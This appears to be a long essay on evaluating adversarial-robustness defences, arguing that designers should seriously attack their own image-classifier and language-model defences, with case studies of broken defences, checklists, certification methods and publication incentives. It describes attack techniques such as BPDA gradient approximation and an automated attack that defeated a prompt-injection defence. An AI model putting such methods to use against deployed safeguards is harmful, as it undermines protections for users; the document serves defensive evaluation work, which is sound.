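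The table's 6% chance of a flaw after 40 hours would be far too optimistic here, because each round of repairs removed only the flaws that these analysts could find. Schneier thought the client was in one way worse off, because he now had a written analysis and an algorithm whose faults were no longer obvious. Designers who attack and repair their own defence several times face the same problem.

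### Public scrutiny of ciphers

Schneier, in *Schneier's Law*, writes that anyone, from a beginner to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that he himself can't break. He quotes Charles Babbage, who noticed in 1864 that everyone with a little knowledge of codes was convinced he could write one that nobody else could read. We should expect this, because designers who think of an attack will usually change the design to stop it, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones they didn't think of.

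Sometimes designers think of the right attack and wrongly decide that it can't work. PixelDefend, one of the defences re-tested in 2018, uses an image-generating network to clean each picture before classification. Its designers dismissed an attack on the whole system because they expected the gradient to vanish over so many steps and the attack to take too much computation. They claimed 46% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% by using BPDA to approximate the gradient of the cleaning stage.

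Cryptographers require designers to do some analysis of attacks on their own schemes, but don't rely on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses new encryption standards through open competitions. NIST doesn't require a proof of security, but its *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* tells entrants in its competition for ciphers that resist quantum computers to summarise the known attacks on their scheme and estimate how much work each would take. It also encourages them to supply weakened versions so that others can study how the attacks scale.

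This requires less than the strong form of the self-attack norm, because entrants need only cover known attacks. NIST can ask for less because other cryptographers then spend years trying to break the entries. SIDH was still under consideration when Castryck and Decru broke it. Jao told Quanta Magazine that he was disappointed, "but also, at least it got broken now". In 1999, Schneier similarly compared the hundreds of thousands of hours spent analysing DES, then a standard cipher, with the handful that a consultant can offer.

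Machine learning has no comparable crowd of testers, because far more papers propose defences than re-test them. The designers' own attack may be the only serious one a defence receives for years, so they have more reason to do it well.

Occasionally, both the authors and outside researchers attack a defence. The Progent paper, which presents a rule-checking defence for AI agents, reports an attack on the language model that updates the rules. Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated and extended that test. Their attack was fairly weak, but two separate failed attacks are better evidence that the defence works than one.

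### Objections

**Designers already attack their own defences, and others still break them.** Designers had tried adaptive attacks on ten of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study. The strongest example for this objection is asymmetrical adversarial training, whose designers "seemed to have done everything right", in Tramèr and colleagues' words. They had tested each detector separately and written a reasonable attack on the whole system, but they still missed a fault in its loss. This is good evidence that a reported self-attack doesn't prove a defence is robust.

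The 2020 study is much weaker evidence that self-attack is useless. Designers who break their own defence usually abandon or repair it, so almost all the self-attacks in published papers are ones that failed to find a flaw. We can't learn from the study how many bad defences went unpublished because their designers had tested them properly.

Self-attack has also worked in a few cases. Athalye and colleagues listed checks for masked gradients and noted that Mądry and colleagues had run all of them. The robustness that Mądry and colleagues claimed held up. The designers of the other defence that held up had also tested it honestly, and their modest claim needed no correction.

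**A defence can be useful even if it only makes attacks take more effort.** Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust than another just because an attack takes ten seconds against it instead of one. They are right about robust accuracy, but a tenfold increase in running time can still help a company that faces thousands of small-time fraudsters.

Designers who make this more modest claim still have to attack their defence, because they need to know how much effort the easiest attack takes, and they can't learn that by replaying old attacks. The added effort may also be trivial. For example, breaking rot-14 takes only one more guess than breaking rot-13. Designers should report the increase in effort that remains after they have seriously tried to reduce it, and should not describe the defence as secure.

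**Real attackers often can't see inside the model.** Carlini and colleagues reply that a defence that resists a fully informed (white-box) attacker also resists a less informed one, but not the other way round. This is a good reason to prefer white-box tests, but a defence that fails one might still protect a private system. One of the defences broken in 2018 rebuilds each picture from patches of clean ones. After talking to its designers, Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that it might do better against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it chose the patches.

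Designers in this position can state a narrower threat model and attack the defence with only the access it allows. Carlini wants more papers of this kind, provided the limits are realistic. Designers may limit what the attacker knows and can do, but not which attack the attacker uses. Athalye and colleagues think that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method, and query the model.

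In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini accepted that secrecy and frequent changes might be the best protection available for deep learning. He would still prefer companies to publish their methods, because secrecy only makes bugs harder to find and doesn't remove them. Secrecy also shuts out friendly outsiders who could find flaws the designers missed, so a company that relies on it has more reason to test its own defence thoroughly.

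**Designers can't be blamed for missing a difficult attack.** This objection is fair, and it suggests judging designers by what researchers knew when the defence was published. An attacker always goes second and can wait for new research. Designers whose defences were broken in 2018 had a better excuse than those in the 2020 study, because they published before BPDA existed.

But people can often see that something is wrong without knowing how to exploit it. The designers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack on the adversarially trained version. When they used images made to fool a different model, accuracy fell to 67%, a standard sign of gradient masking. They could have concluded from their own results, without BPDA, that 80% was too high.

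It is therefore reasonable to expect designers to find any break that a few days' work with published tools would uncover, and to investigate results that make no sense. If a break would need a new idea or months of work, they need only say what they tried and for how long, and release what others need to continue. For defences that take a lot of computation to train, the trained model is the most important thing to release. One version of ME-Net, a defence that deletes pixels, would have taken about ten years of processor time to train adversarially. Tramèr and colleagues could not get a trained copy, so they left that version untested.

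### A mathematical certificate instead of an attack

Some designers avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that a defence works. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance of a given input can alter the model's answer. It covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has invented yet.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how quickly the model's output can change. Suppose a classifier chooses between two categories according to whether its score $f(x)$ is positive or negative, and that moving the input by a distance $d$ can never change the score by more than $K\,d$. An attacker then has to move the input at least

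$$r=\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

to change the answer. With a score of 0.6 and $K=1$, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.6. The difficulty is that the limits for separate layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a change give $K=2^{10}=1{,}024$, and the certified distance shrinks to about 0.0006. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change at all.

Until recently this worked only for small models, most of them with no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled it to models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These models improved on earlier ones of this type by up to 8% at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is still a small change, since a picture of 224 by 224 pixels reaches this distance if every value moves by about two thirds of one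 brightness level out of 255.

The other main method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any model. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning category gets at least a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $p_2$, the certified distance is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

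where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $r$ is about 0.64. The system can only estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

The share of test images that a model gets right with a certificate is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and the share it still gets right under attack is an upper bound. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs in principle, but noted that the best defences without proofs often seemed far more robust. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that a notable gap between certified and measured robustness remains for that method. Designers who have a certificate can still attack their model to find out how much of the gap is real robustness that the proof missed.

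A certificate also guarantees less about a deployed system than people may assume. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the certified answer is stable but may still be wrong. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would get a certificate for all of them. An adversarial example can get one too, if the attacker moves it far enough into the wrong category. Published scores avoid this problem because researchers count only images whose correct label they know, but the operator of a real system doesn't have the labels. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search.

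The proof also covers only the inputs that somebody has checked and the kind of change it measures. Rotating a picture slightly can move it well outside the certified distance, although it looks almost the same to a person. Prompts have no natural distance limit, so designers have no certificate for most defences of language models and have to test them with attacks.

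## What a serious attempt to break a defence consists of

Designers who can't prove that their defence works have to attack it, and two papers explain how to do this properly. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from mistakes they had seen in published evaluations. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues sorted the attacks they had used on thirteen defences into six themes. Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow their list mindlessly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't. The six themes aren't a fixed procedure either, since none applied to more than seven of the thirteen defences.

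### From threat model to final figure

Put in order, the advice in the two papers comes to seven steps.

1. **Fix the threat model.** The designers write it down before they attack anything. If they leave this until they have seen the results, they can shrink the claim to fit whatever the attack failed to do. The limits should be realistic, too. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could afford 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

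2. **Reproduce an existing attack.** An outsider first reruns the designers' own attack and checks that it gives the published figure. Designers can start by running a standard attack on the same model without the defence, where it should nearly always succeed. If it fails there, the attack code is probably faulty. Designers who invent a new attack can try it on an old defence that others have already broken.

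3. **List reasons why attacks might be failing.** One detector in the 2020 study added random noise to each image and rejected it if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Tramèr and colleagues worked out that it caught existing attacks for two reasons. Some attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so a little noise could change it back. Others made the classifier abnormally confident. The researchers therefore altered each image until its scores matched those of a real picture from another category, averaging over the noise as they went. The detector caught none of these images, although its designers had reported catching 71% of attacks.

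4. **Attack the whole system.** Another defence compressed each image before classifying it. Its designers fooled the bare classifier, compressed the altered images and found that most of the damage had gone. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the attack and needed to change about 15 pixels, the same as with no defence. With a complicated defence, it can be better to find the part that matters. One classifier in the study added up four terms to score each category, but only one term differed much between categories. An attack on that term alone cut accuracy below 5%.

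5. **Choose a loss that rises only when the attack improves.** Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss consistent. A designer can test a loss by imagining a perfect optimiser and asking whether the highest possible value would fool the system. The loss that the designers of asymmetrical adversarial training used fails this test, because it could reward raising the wrong detector's score.

6. **Vary the optimiser.** This means trying more steps, other step sizes and several starting points, and then a different kind of attack. The designers of one defence ran three attacks that were nearly identical, so a setting that spoiled one was likely to spoil all three. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the model's final label.

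7. **Report the strongest result for each input.** With $A$ for the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ for the image that attack $a$ makes from $x_i$, the figure to report is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right].$$

Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 60 in a set of 100, and another fools images 41 to 90. Separately, they leave 40% and 50% accuracy. Together they fool 90 images, so the accuracy to report is 10%. Designers who reported only the result of the stronger attack would overstate accuracy fourfold.

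Tramèr and colleagues' six themes come under a more general rule, which is to keep the attack simple. Their attacks were always simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. They started with plain gradient descent and added a complication only when it failed.

The team also broke its own rules when that was quicker. One defence takes a majority vote among three models, so an attacker has to fool only two of them. The team attacked the average of the three models' outputs, although this loss can rise when the third model becomes more certain of a wrong answer that the attacker doesn't need. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so the team saw no need for a better loss.

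### Cheap checks and why they work

Several checks only require rerunning an attack with different settings. In each case, one of the two results should logically be stronger, so the opposite outcome points to a fault.

**More steps should never weaken an attack.** A run of 200 steps includes the first 100, so an attack that keeps the best image it finds can't do worse by running longer. For the same reason, an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had stopped too early.

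**A looser limit should never weaken an attack.** Any change allowed under a limit of 0.1 is also allowed under a limit of 0.2.

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker who can see inside the model can also run any black-box attack. If a search without gradients finds adversarial examples for images on which PGD failed, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues advise examining those images to find out why.

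An attack that can change the input without limit should always succeed, because it could replace the whole input with a real example of another category. One defence in the 2020 study protects speech recognition by transcribing part of a recording and comparing the result with the transcript of the whole. Its designers attacked it with no limit on the added noise, and the attack sometimes failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from this that the attack contained an error, although they never saw its code. Their own version succeeded every time, with a typical change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 units without the defence.

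A defence that relies on randomness should be easy to attack once the randomness is switched off. If an attack still fails when the defence makes the same random choice every time, something other than the randomness is stopping it. Once it works, the designers can restore the randomness gradually and measure how much the attack's success rate falls.

A failed check shows that the reported robustness is unreliable, but not how far it is from the true value. A weak attack that behaves as expected can also pass all of these checks.

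### The grey image

Some claims of robustness are impossible whatever the defence. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5. Every value $x_j$ satisfies

$$|x_j-0.5|\le 0.5,$$

so the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, say "cat". For every picture that doesn't show a cat, the attacker can submit the grey square and get a wrong answer. With ten categories of equal size, only the cats can survive, and they make up a tenth of the pictures. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%.

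Random answers don't help. If the classifier labels the grey square as category $k$ with probability $p_k$, its average accuracy on the square is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{1}{10}\,p_k=\frac{1}{10}.$$

If the categories differ in size, the ceiling is the share of the largest one.

One paper in the 2020 study reported nearly 40% accuracy at this limit. The defence's designers plotted accuracy against the size of the change and called the falling curve "crucial evidence" that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because the curve should have fallen much further. They found that a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code made the gradient numerically unstable. After they removed it, changed the loss and repeated the attack from several starting points, accuracy at a much smaller limit fell from a reported 57% to below 5%. Sabre's designers reported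 92.66% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, and GPT-4 flagged that figure as suspicious when Carlini gave it the checklist and a screenshot of the paper.

The same reasoning sets an upper limit for other distance measures. For a typical handwritten digit, a real image of some other digit lies within an $\ell_2$ distance of 9, so no defence can make that digit safe beyond that distance.

### Planting an adversarial example

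When an attack finds no adversarial example, either none exists or the attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) give a way to tell which in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test image, they built a model that definitely has an adversarial example and ran the defence designers' attack on it.

1. Make 999 randomly altered copies inside the permitted limit and one copy at its very edge.
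2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one. Train this layer to give one answer for the original and the 999 copies, and another for the copy at the edge.
3. Check that the new layer sorts all of them correctly. The copy at the edge is then an adversarial example by construction.
4. Run the designers' original attack on the new model and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

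An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 small photographs. They also tried random guessing on each model, because a test that guessing can pass is a poor measure of an attack. Defences with a detector needed two versions of the test. In one the attacker has to avoid the detector, and in the other to set it off, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector.

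They applied the test to thirteen published defences, six of which were also in the 2020 study. All thirteen evaluations were weak, and the test caught eleven. One of the two it missed used an attack that pushed images away from the model's own answer instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this fault because the planted models never misclassify the original image. In the other, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

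Two of the eleven defences had not been broken before. In one case, the designers' attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, which the researchers traced to code that let part of the model change during the attack. After they fixed the code and ran 75 steps instead of 20, accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. In the other case, the original attack had ignored the detector, and a new attack cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

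Every evaluation in the sample was weak, so the results don't show how often the test would reject a sound one. The test may be somewhat too strict, because four of the thirteen improved attacks also failed it even though they broke their targets. Zimmermann and colleagues think even stronger attacks may exist in those cases.

The test could save reviewers a lot of work. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reviewer who sees an attack fail this test doesn't have to break the defence, just as a reader who finds an error in a proof doesn't have to show that the theorem is false. The experiments took about 2,500 hours on consumer graphics cards, or roughly 190 hours per defence.

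### Six signs that an attack has failed

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that monitors an attack as it runs. The program checks for six signs that the attack is failing, each with a suggested fix.

| Sign | How the program detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the calculation returns an error | Approximate the faulty component (BPDA) |
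| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many random changes |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that wasn't one | Return the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Wrong model attacked | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
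| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on changes | Change the loss |

The third sign was new, and Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. Designers who used any of these implementations could have recorded the attack as failing on an image where it had already succeeded.

They tested the program on seven published defences with suspect evaluations, using 100 images for each. All seven evaluations showed at least one sign, and two sound evaluations showed none. The original attacks had left the defences with between 32% and 95% accuracy, which fell to between 0% and 9% after the attacks were repaired. The researchers had chosen these defences because earlier work had found such mistakes, so flagging all seven is less impressive than it sounds.

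Pintor and colleagues then checked six other robust models, five of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, using two attacks from AutoAttack. Even with no limit on how much they could change an image, both attacks got stuck on some images for every model. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not lower the accuracy of any of the models. This could be a false alarm, because a search can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within the small region that the threat model allows. When Yao and colleagues searched for better attacks on five leading RobustBench models, they gained almost nothing.

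Pintor and colleagues' test points to a cause and a repair, but it works only for attacks that follow gradients. The test that plants an adversarial example works for any kind of attack, but it doesn't explain why the attack is weak. Software can apply some of the repairs, but Pintor and colleagues say that the last two, which require a new loss, are hard to automate.

### Testing a language-model defence

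Most of these tools depend on a numerical limit on changes, which prompts don't have. Nasr and colleagues therefore give more practical advice.

Designers should first spend some time trying to break the defence by hand, which needs no special software. They should also release its code and make the defence easy for outsiders to prompt. Companies that hire human testers should tell them about every defence in the system.

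Automatic attacks are worth running too, but designers can stop them too soon. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack Data Sentinel, its early attempts all failed and scored low. Partway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. Designers with a smaller budget might have stopped before then and concluded that the defence was holding. Scores rose steadily against other defences, so designers can't use progress against one defence to predict progress against another.

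Finally, they advise against relying on automatic graders alone. A grader can overstate the strength of the attack by accepting worthless replies, or of the defence by missing successful attacks. Even the rule-based checks in the team's own competition sometimes misjudged an entry, and human judges had to settle appeals. Designers should read a sample of the attempts marked as failures as well as those marked as successes, because any successes the grader missed will be among the failures.

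### Reporting the effort

Carlini and colleagues ask designers to list every attack they ran and its settings, above all the number of steps. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. They don't ask how many people worked on the attacks or for how long.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that designers copy old attacks without adapting them partly because papers about breaking defences leave out the attempts that failed. Designers could help by describing which attacks failed against their own defence and why they think each one failed. An outsider could then avoid repeating the work, or notice a mistake in it.

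A paper can describe its attempt to break its own defence in a few lines. In a hypothetical example, two of the authors, neither of whom had attacked a defence before, each spent 35 hours on the attempt. They tried six attacks and used 400 hours of processor time. The best attack lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%, and they stopped after three different losses made no further difference. An expert reading this might decide that beginners could have missed a lot in 70 hours, while another group could see which losses to skip.

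Current reporting falls well short of this, even among attackers. Zimmermann and colleagues report their computation but not their working time, and Nasr and colleagues don't report their hours either.

None of these researchers proposes a minimum number of hours. The nearest thing is Carlini's 2018 advice on how much computation to use. He recommended at least 1,000 steps of an iterative attack and at least ten random starting points, and suggested trying a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images. He later marked the page as out of date and referred readers to the 2019 checklist. The checklist relies more on whether the attack has stopped improving, and mentions cases where that took a million steps.

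A minimum number of hours would be hard to set fairly, because an expert may do in an afternoon what takes a newcomer weeks. Designers could also easily meet it by running the same weak attack for longer. A minimum standard for the attack itself would avoid both problems. For image classifiers, it could require designers to show that their attack finds a planted adversarial example at least 95% of the time.

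## How the norm is enforced, and where enforcement fails

A minimum standard for self-attacks would change little unless somebody enforced it. Reviewers could reject papers that fall short. Outsiders could also break weak defences after publication, but this would enforce the standard only if the designers lost something as a result. Both kinds of enforcement exist but are weak, and designers have reasons to stop attacking their own defences early.

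### Why designers stop early

In his post about the thirteen defences, Carlini wrote that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try seriously to break it, because conferences don't accept negative results. He did not think anyone set out to do a bad evaluation, but a good one takes time that nobody requires designers to spend.

A simple calculation shows how much pressure it would take to outweigh this. Suppose a defence is unsound. Let $V$ be what publishing it is worth to the designers, $s$ the chance that somebody later breaks it, and $L$ what that break would cost them. Publishing is then worth $V-sL$ on average, and finding the flaw first is worth nothing. As far as their careers go, the designers do better by finding the flaw only if

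$$sL>V.$$

If outsiders break one unsound defence in ten, a break has to harm the designers more than ten times as much as publication helped them for them to be better off finding the flaw first. Stricter reviewers would make the unsound defence harder to publish, but they wouldn't make finding the flaw more rewarding. The calculation leaves out the designers' honesty and the chance that they could repair a flaw and publish something better. Both probably help explain why most of the designers in the 2020 study tried an adaptive attack.

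### Too few reviewers who know what to look for

Each major machine learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 defences when Carlini wrote his post, and he thought that one or two were very likely to reach a reviewer with no expertise in testing them. This is likely even if each submission has only a 5% chance of getting no expert reviewer. Out of 75 submissions, about four would then get none, and the chance that every submission gets an expert would be only 2%.

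S&P accepted two papers, Sabre and AI-Guardian, with errors that reviewers could have spotted without any skill at attacking. Carlini points out that Sabre reported 83% accuracy on ordinary images and 94% on attacked ones. The designers explained that their filter had removed noise from the images, and Carlini replied that, if so, leaving an image alone would be a stronger attack than any in the paper. AI-Guardian reported that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image still couldn't fool the classifier, although almost every digit in the dataset lies entirely within that area.

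Carlini guesses that people don't realise how hard such defences are to build. A reviewer who knew little theory would still call for an expert if a paper claimed to settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Reviewers don't seem to do the same when a paper claims that its defence nearly solves adversarial examples.

Workload makes this worse. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) puts that year's submissions to NeurIPS at more than 27,000, about ten times the number a decade earlier. Reviewers are unpaid. The best may get free registration, and those who write poor reviews risk having their own papers rejected, but conferences rarely carry out that threat. Schaeffer and colleagues add that even a keen reviewer has only a few weeks, and that in their experience proving a deep flaw takes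 much longer. A specialist broke the honeypot defence in an afternoon, so for image defences the shortage of experts probably matters more than the shortage of time.

### What the conferences require

The leading security conferences now have rules that help an attacker, but none tells designers to attack their own defence. USENIX, which runs one of these conferences, still requires in its 2027 guidance that every paper on machine learning security describe the attacker, the exposed parts of the system, and how general and practical the attack is. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has almost the same rule and also requires the evaluation to be linked to the threat model. A strict reviewer could read this as a demand for an adaptive attack.

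| Conference | Threat model | Code and data | Adaptive attack by the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security, 2026 and 2027 | Required for work on machine learning security | Required at submission for 2026 and within three days of it for 2027, or a reason for withholding them | Not mentioned |
| ACM CCS, 2026 | Required for the same kind of work, unless the authors justify leaving it out | Required within three days of submission, or a reason | Not mentioned |
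| IEEE S&P, 2026 and 2027 | No specific rule | Strongly encouraged | Not mentioned |

Rules on sharing code could do the most to make breaks quicker, because attackers have often had to rebuild defences from written descriptions. In the call for artifacts (the code, data and models behind a paper) for its 2026 conference, USENIX said it would reject even an accepted paper if the authors withheld their code without a good reason. A committee then checks that the material is available.

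Checking whether the code runs and reproduces the results is optional, and wouldn't detect a weak attack. ME-Net would have passed this check, because the weak attack in its own paper reproduced the published accuracy.

IEEE S&P warns readers in a different way, by publishing each accepted paper with a short review that lists the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors may print a reply. Reviewers who doubted a self-attack could say so in public without rejecting the paper. *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* set out the same arrangement. But the warning depends on a reviewer noticing the problem, and the authors can have a concern removed by dealing with it before the final version.

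NeurIPS relies on a general checklist, which covers things like experimental set-up and limitations, and rejects papers that leave it out. The checklist applies to every kind of machine learning paper, so it is poorly suited to finding a badly chosen loss function in an attack.

### What happens to a broken paper

Usually very little happens to a flawed paper after it is accepted. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that could remove it and no way for anyone to attach a correction. The conferences can't force authors to withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit the mistake. One conference, ICLR, allows public comments, but few people see them. In the Sabre case, an appeal to the programme chairs of a security conference also achieved nothing.

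People who find an error often have little reason to write it up. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its designers had tuned the standard one badly. He reported this only on social media because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. They also mention that a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper. This is weak evidence, since short commentaries generally attract fewer citations than the work they discuss.

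They argue for a reform in their paper and acknowledge relying on anecdotes and personal experience. They took part in several of the disputes they use as examples. But anyone can check whether a conference has a procedure for corrections, so readers can confirm the gap in the rules without relying on the anecdotes.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. The count includes only known breaks, so it leaves out weak defences that nobody has attacked.

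Later researchers sometimes build on these defences without knowing that they are broken. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues said there were many examples of this. They told designers to compare new work with an older defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack, not its published accuracy, but did not count how often designers get this wrong.

Using the published figure can also hurt honest designers. ME-Net with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 50%, but Tramèr and colleagues measured only 32% when they re-tested it. A new defence with a true accuracy of 40% would be eight points better than ME-Net, but a reviewer who relied on the original paper would think it was ten points worse. The RobustBench leaderboard partly solves this problem for image classifiers by listing the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, but most language-model defences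 have no such record.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines of Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention. It gives no figures, but the claim may be true of image classifiers, where many researchers now know the common mistakes. The claim is hard to reconcile with the two S&P papers, and harder to reconcile with the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested in 2025.

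In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini took a view between the two. He said researchers had become very good at evaluating defences correctly "if you try hard", but still kept publishing defences that undergraduates could break. If he is right, giving people a reason to follow the advice on how to attack a defence will help more than giving them more advice.

### Rewards for breaking a defence

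Companies pay outsiders to attack their products. Anthropic, for example, has offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. But someone who breaks a defence from a research paper usually gets no money and only modest credit.

Conference rules may even discourage papers that break a single defence. ACM CCS wants attacks that carry over to other models, and treats collections of examples and trial-and-error probes as out of scope. That rule suits papers that announce a new kind of attack, but breaking one defence often means finding one mistake in one program. The result may not apply to anything else, yet publishing it may be the only way to correct the record. ACM CCS also excludes papers that review and organise earlier research, while USENIX and S&P accept them if they offer new insight. A researcher who breaks ten related defences therefore has a better chance of publishing than one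 who breaks a single defence.

Prizes for security research can favour builders too. The Internet Defense Prize, which Meta funds and USENIX awards, is for research with a prototype that makes the internet more secure, particularly through prevention and defence. USENIX said in its 2026 call that the prize recognises the direction of the research "and not necessarily its progress to date". This may encourage ambitious projects, but it gives designers no extra reason to test whether their prototype survives an attack.

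Carlini has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks an adversarial-example defence accepted at one of four leading security conferences and sends him the attack before he posts his own. He left out machine learning conferences because they accept too many such defences. He also asked people not to rush, and said he would probably still buy dinner for someone whose good attack came second. He made the offer because he was surprised that dozens of people weren't already racing to break these papers. This is less surprising given the work involved. The attack may take an afternoon, but checking it, contacting the designers and writing a paper take much longer, and Carlini's exchanges with Sabre's designers went on for months.

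### Legal duties

Laws on adversarial testing apply to companies that supply AI systems, not to researchers who propose a defence in a paper. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, using their own staff or outside testers. The tests have to reflect the state of the art, but the Act doesn't set a minimum number of hours or a measure of how strong the attack must be. A developer could therefore have the same problem as a conference reviewer, who can see that somebody attempted an attack but can't easily tell whether it was a good one.

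### When to publish a break: the dispute over Glaze

Even a researcher who has broken a defence may face pressure to keep quiet for a time. In 2024, Carlini had a public dispute with Ben Zhao, the University of Chicago professor whose group built Glaze. Zhao had posted messages about Carlini on a chat server with 15,000 members, and Carlini thought Zhao was portraying him as someone who didn't care about improving security. Carlini's reply is the fullest account of how he decides when to publish.

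Carlini waits to publish a flaw if the developers can repair it and publishes quickly if they can't. He gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that let him extract training data from ChatGPT. He also waited for OpenAI to act on an attack that could copy part of a model for a few hundred dollars. Another team found the same attack independently and published it a week after he did, so a flaw may not stay secret for long even if its discoverer keeps quiet.

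An update to Glaze can't protect pictures already online, so he thought each day of delay would only mean more artists posting pictures they believed were protected. He and his co-authors sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but they didn't wait for a new version of the tool.

Zhao's group also has a reasonable case. It had never promised permanent protection, and it changed the tool after seeing the attack, which could have helped artists who had not yet posted their work. But publishing the attack showed forgers how to defeat the protection on pictures already online, and some of them might never have worked that out themselves. Carlini overlooks this harm in his comparison with a broken cipher. When he says that most of the damage has already been done, he counts everyone who could be harmed, including people who will be harmed only if a forger learns the method.

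Whether people can act on news of a flaw seems to matter as much as whether developers can fix it. As a student, Carlini found a flaw in his university's enrolment system that nobody was left to fix, and he kept it to himself for four years. Students had to use the system, so a warning would not have protected them. Artists, however, can stop relying on Glaze once they know it is weak. The attack on Glaze was also simple, so forgers would probably have found it soon. Both points favour publishing the Glaze attack early, but they would count for less if it had been hard to discover.

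USENIX expects researchers to tell the responsible parties about a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, and may reject a paper whose authors delayed without a convincing ethical argument. S&P requires authors to do so by the time they reply to reviewers, except in unusual cases. Both conferences' rules cover private warnings, but neither sets how long researchers should wait for a repair that can't protect everyone.

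### Remedies

**Tools for reviewers** have the best experimental support. The test that plants an adversarial example caught eleven of thirteen weak evaluations. Researchers also often use unverified attack code, or compare attacks that had different amounts of computation. To address this, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, software that runs gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. This would help designers avoid a faulty version of a standard attack, but it doesn't adapt the attack to their defence. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers who have such tools accept fewer unsound papers.

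Large independent re-tests have exposed more false claims than anything else, but only after publication and usually because a few people chose to do the work. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for refutations, with the same prestige as ordinary papers. Researchers whose paper is criticised would take part in the review, which should catch unfair attacks. Unlike reviewers, critics could take as long as they needed. In the earlier calculation, the track would raise both $s$, because more people would look for flaws, and $L$, because a refutation would be harder to ignore. The proposal is untested, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot.

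USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), by contrast, ends replication submissions for the 2027 conference. For 2026, USENIX had invited papers that "verify, refute, or refine" earlier results. NeurIPS may now be a better place for this work, because its evaluations and datasets track has begun to count stress-testing and auditing as forms of evaluation.

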